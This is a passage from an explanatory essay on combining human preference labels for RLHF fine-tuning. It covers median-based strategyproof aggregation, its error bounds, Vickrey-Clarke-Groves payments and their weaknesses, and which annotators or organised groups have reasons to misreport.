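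Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Giving that response would produce a total of 9.9, while giving any one labeler her favourite would produce only 1. If there are many possible responses, two options fixed in advance are unlikely to include this shared second choice.

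Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the model can deliver more or less of each feature independently of the others. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from her own comparisons, with a range of plausible values around the estimate.
2. Find the median weight on each feature across labelers, for every combination of values within those ranges.
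3. Choose the policy that does best when judged by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

A median resists exaggeration. Suppose frankness is the only feature, and each member of the majority gives it a weight of +1 while each member of the minority gives it −4. The median is +1, and it stays at +1 if one member of the majority reports 3,000. She could help push it below zero only by claiming to dislike frankness, which would make the model less frank.

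The method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights. When the weights are estimated, an error can put someone on the wrong side of zero, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. The limit on what a labeler can gain by misreporting is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The guarantee also requires each labeler's comparisons to be informative about every way the model might end up behaving, including ways nobody would want.

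The method's shortfall in average welfare is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the left-hand term but increase the right-hand one. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the right-hand term the same. The chatbot data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used had 2,387 annotators, 15 features and about 57 comparisons per person. Bringing the right-hand term down to 1 would take about 85 million comparisons from each annotator. The method may do far better in practice than this bound, but the bound offers no assurance for a dataset of that shape.

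The left-hand term also depends on the median approaching the average as more labelers take part. That assumption is reasonable if preferences are roughly symmetric around the average. In the running example, the average weight is −1 but the median is +1 however many people the developer asks, so the method picks A. When the model can vary each feature independently, only the median's sign matters, and the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

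### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make people report honestly how much they care. The random offers in the Facebook experiment did this for a decision about each person's own account. For a shared decision, economists use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss her report causes everyone else.

Suppose one member of the majority reports 12 instead of 1 and makes A win. The other nine people would have had a total of 16 under B but have only 5 under A, so she has to pay the difference of 11 for a change worth 1 to her. If everyone reports honestly, B wins and nobody pays, because no single report changes the result.

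*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies a payment scheme of this kind to several groups that each submit a reward model. A group that reports no preference between responses doesn't affect training, so it pays nothing. The paper also considers whether charges could leave a group worse off than getting nothing and paying nothing. If the original model almost never gave a group's favourite response and training doesn't make it more common, the group gets almost no benefit, so even a small extra fee could leave it worse off.

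Payments bring back the problem of unequal wealth. If each member of the majority would pay \$3 for A and each member of the minority would pay \$4 for B, honest reports total \$18 for A and \$16 for B. A wins, and each of the 6 majority members pays \$1, because without that member's report B would have won by \$16 to \$15. But A may still be the worse response if the minority is poorer. Distributional weights can correct for this, as long as people can't get a higher weight by misreporting their income or which group they belong to.

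This kind of payment scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If two members of the majority each report 13, A wins by 30 to 16. A would still win by 17 to 16 with either one's report removed, so neither pays anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their method doesn't use them.

### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Most people who label data for chatbots have little to gain from misreporting how much they care. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as paid workers, often crowdworkers or contractors, in managed production systems. In a pool of 2,387 annotators, a member of the majority who always clicks on A raises A's chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point. She has a much stronger reason to finish quickly and pass the quality checks.

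Carelessness and unsettled opinions are probably a bigger problem among annotators than deliberate misreporting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no real opinion on what they are asked, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of whose answers to keep can therefore change the result, but the reversals aren't evidence that anyone lied. Such filtering could also encourage annotators who know about it to exaggerate, because those who want influence do better to sound certain.

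Organised groups and companies have different incentives. A drug maker could gain a great deal if a medical chatbot favoured its products, and a political movement could gain if a chatbot repeated its claims. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but they give this as a hypothetical example, not an observed case. The risk of misreporting seems greatest where anyone can rate answers and a group can coordinate its members, as with the thumbs-up buttons in a public chatbot.

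A strategyproof rule offers little protection against a group that can create extra accounts. In a vote of 60 to 40 for A, a company that prefers B needs only 21 fake voters to win. Verifying voters' identities would help more than changing how the developer combines their answers.

A developer can also estimate what people have at stake from evidence those people don't control. This can fail, since a hospital that gets more kidneys for sicker patients has a reason to describe its patients as sicker than they are. But some stakes are clear without asking anyone to rate them. For example, a Pell Grant can determine whether a low-income student can afford college.
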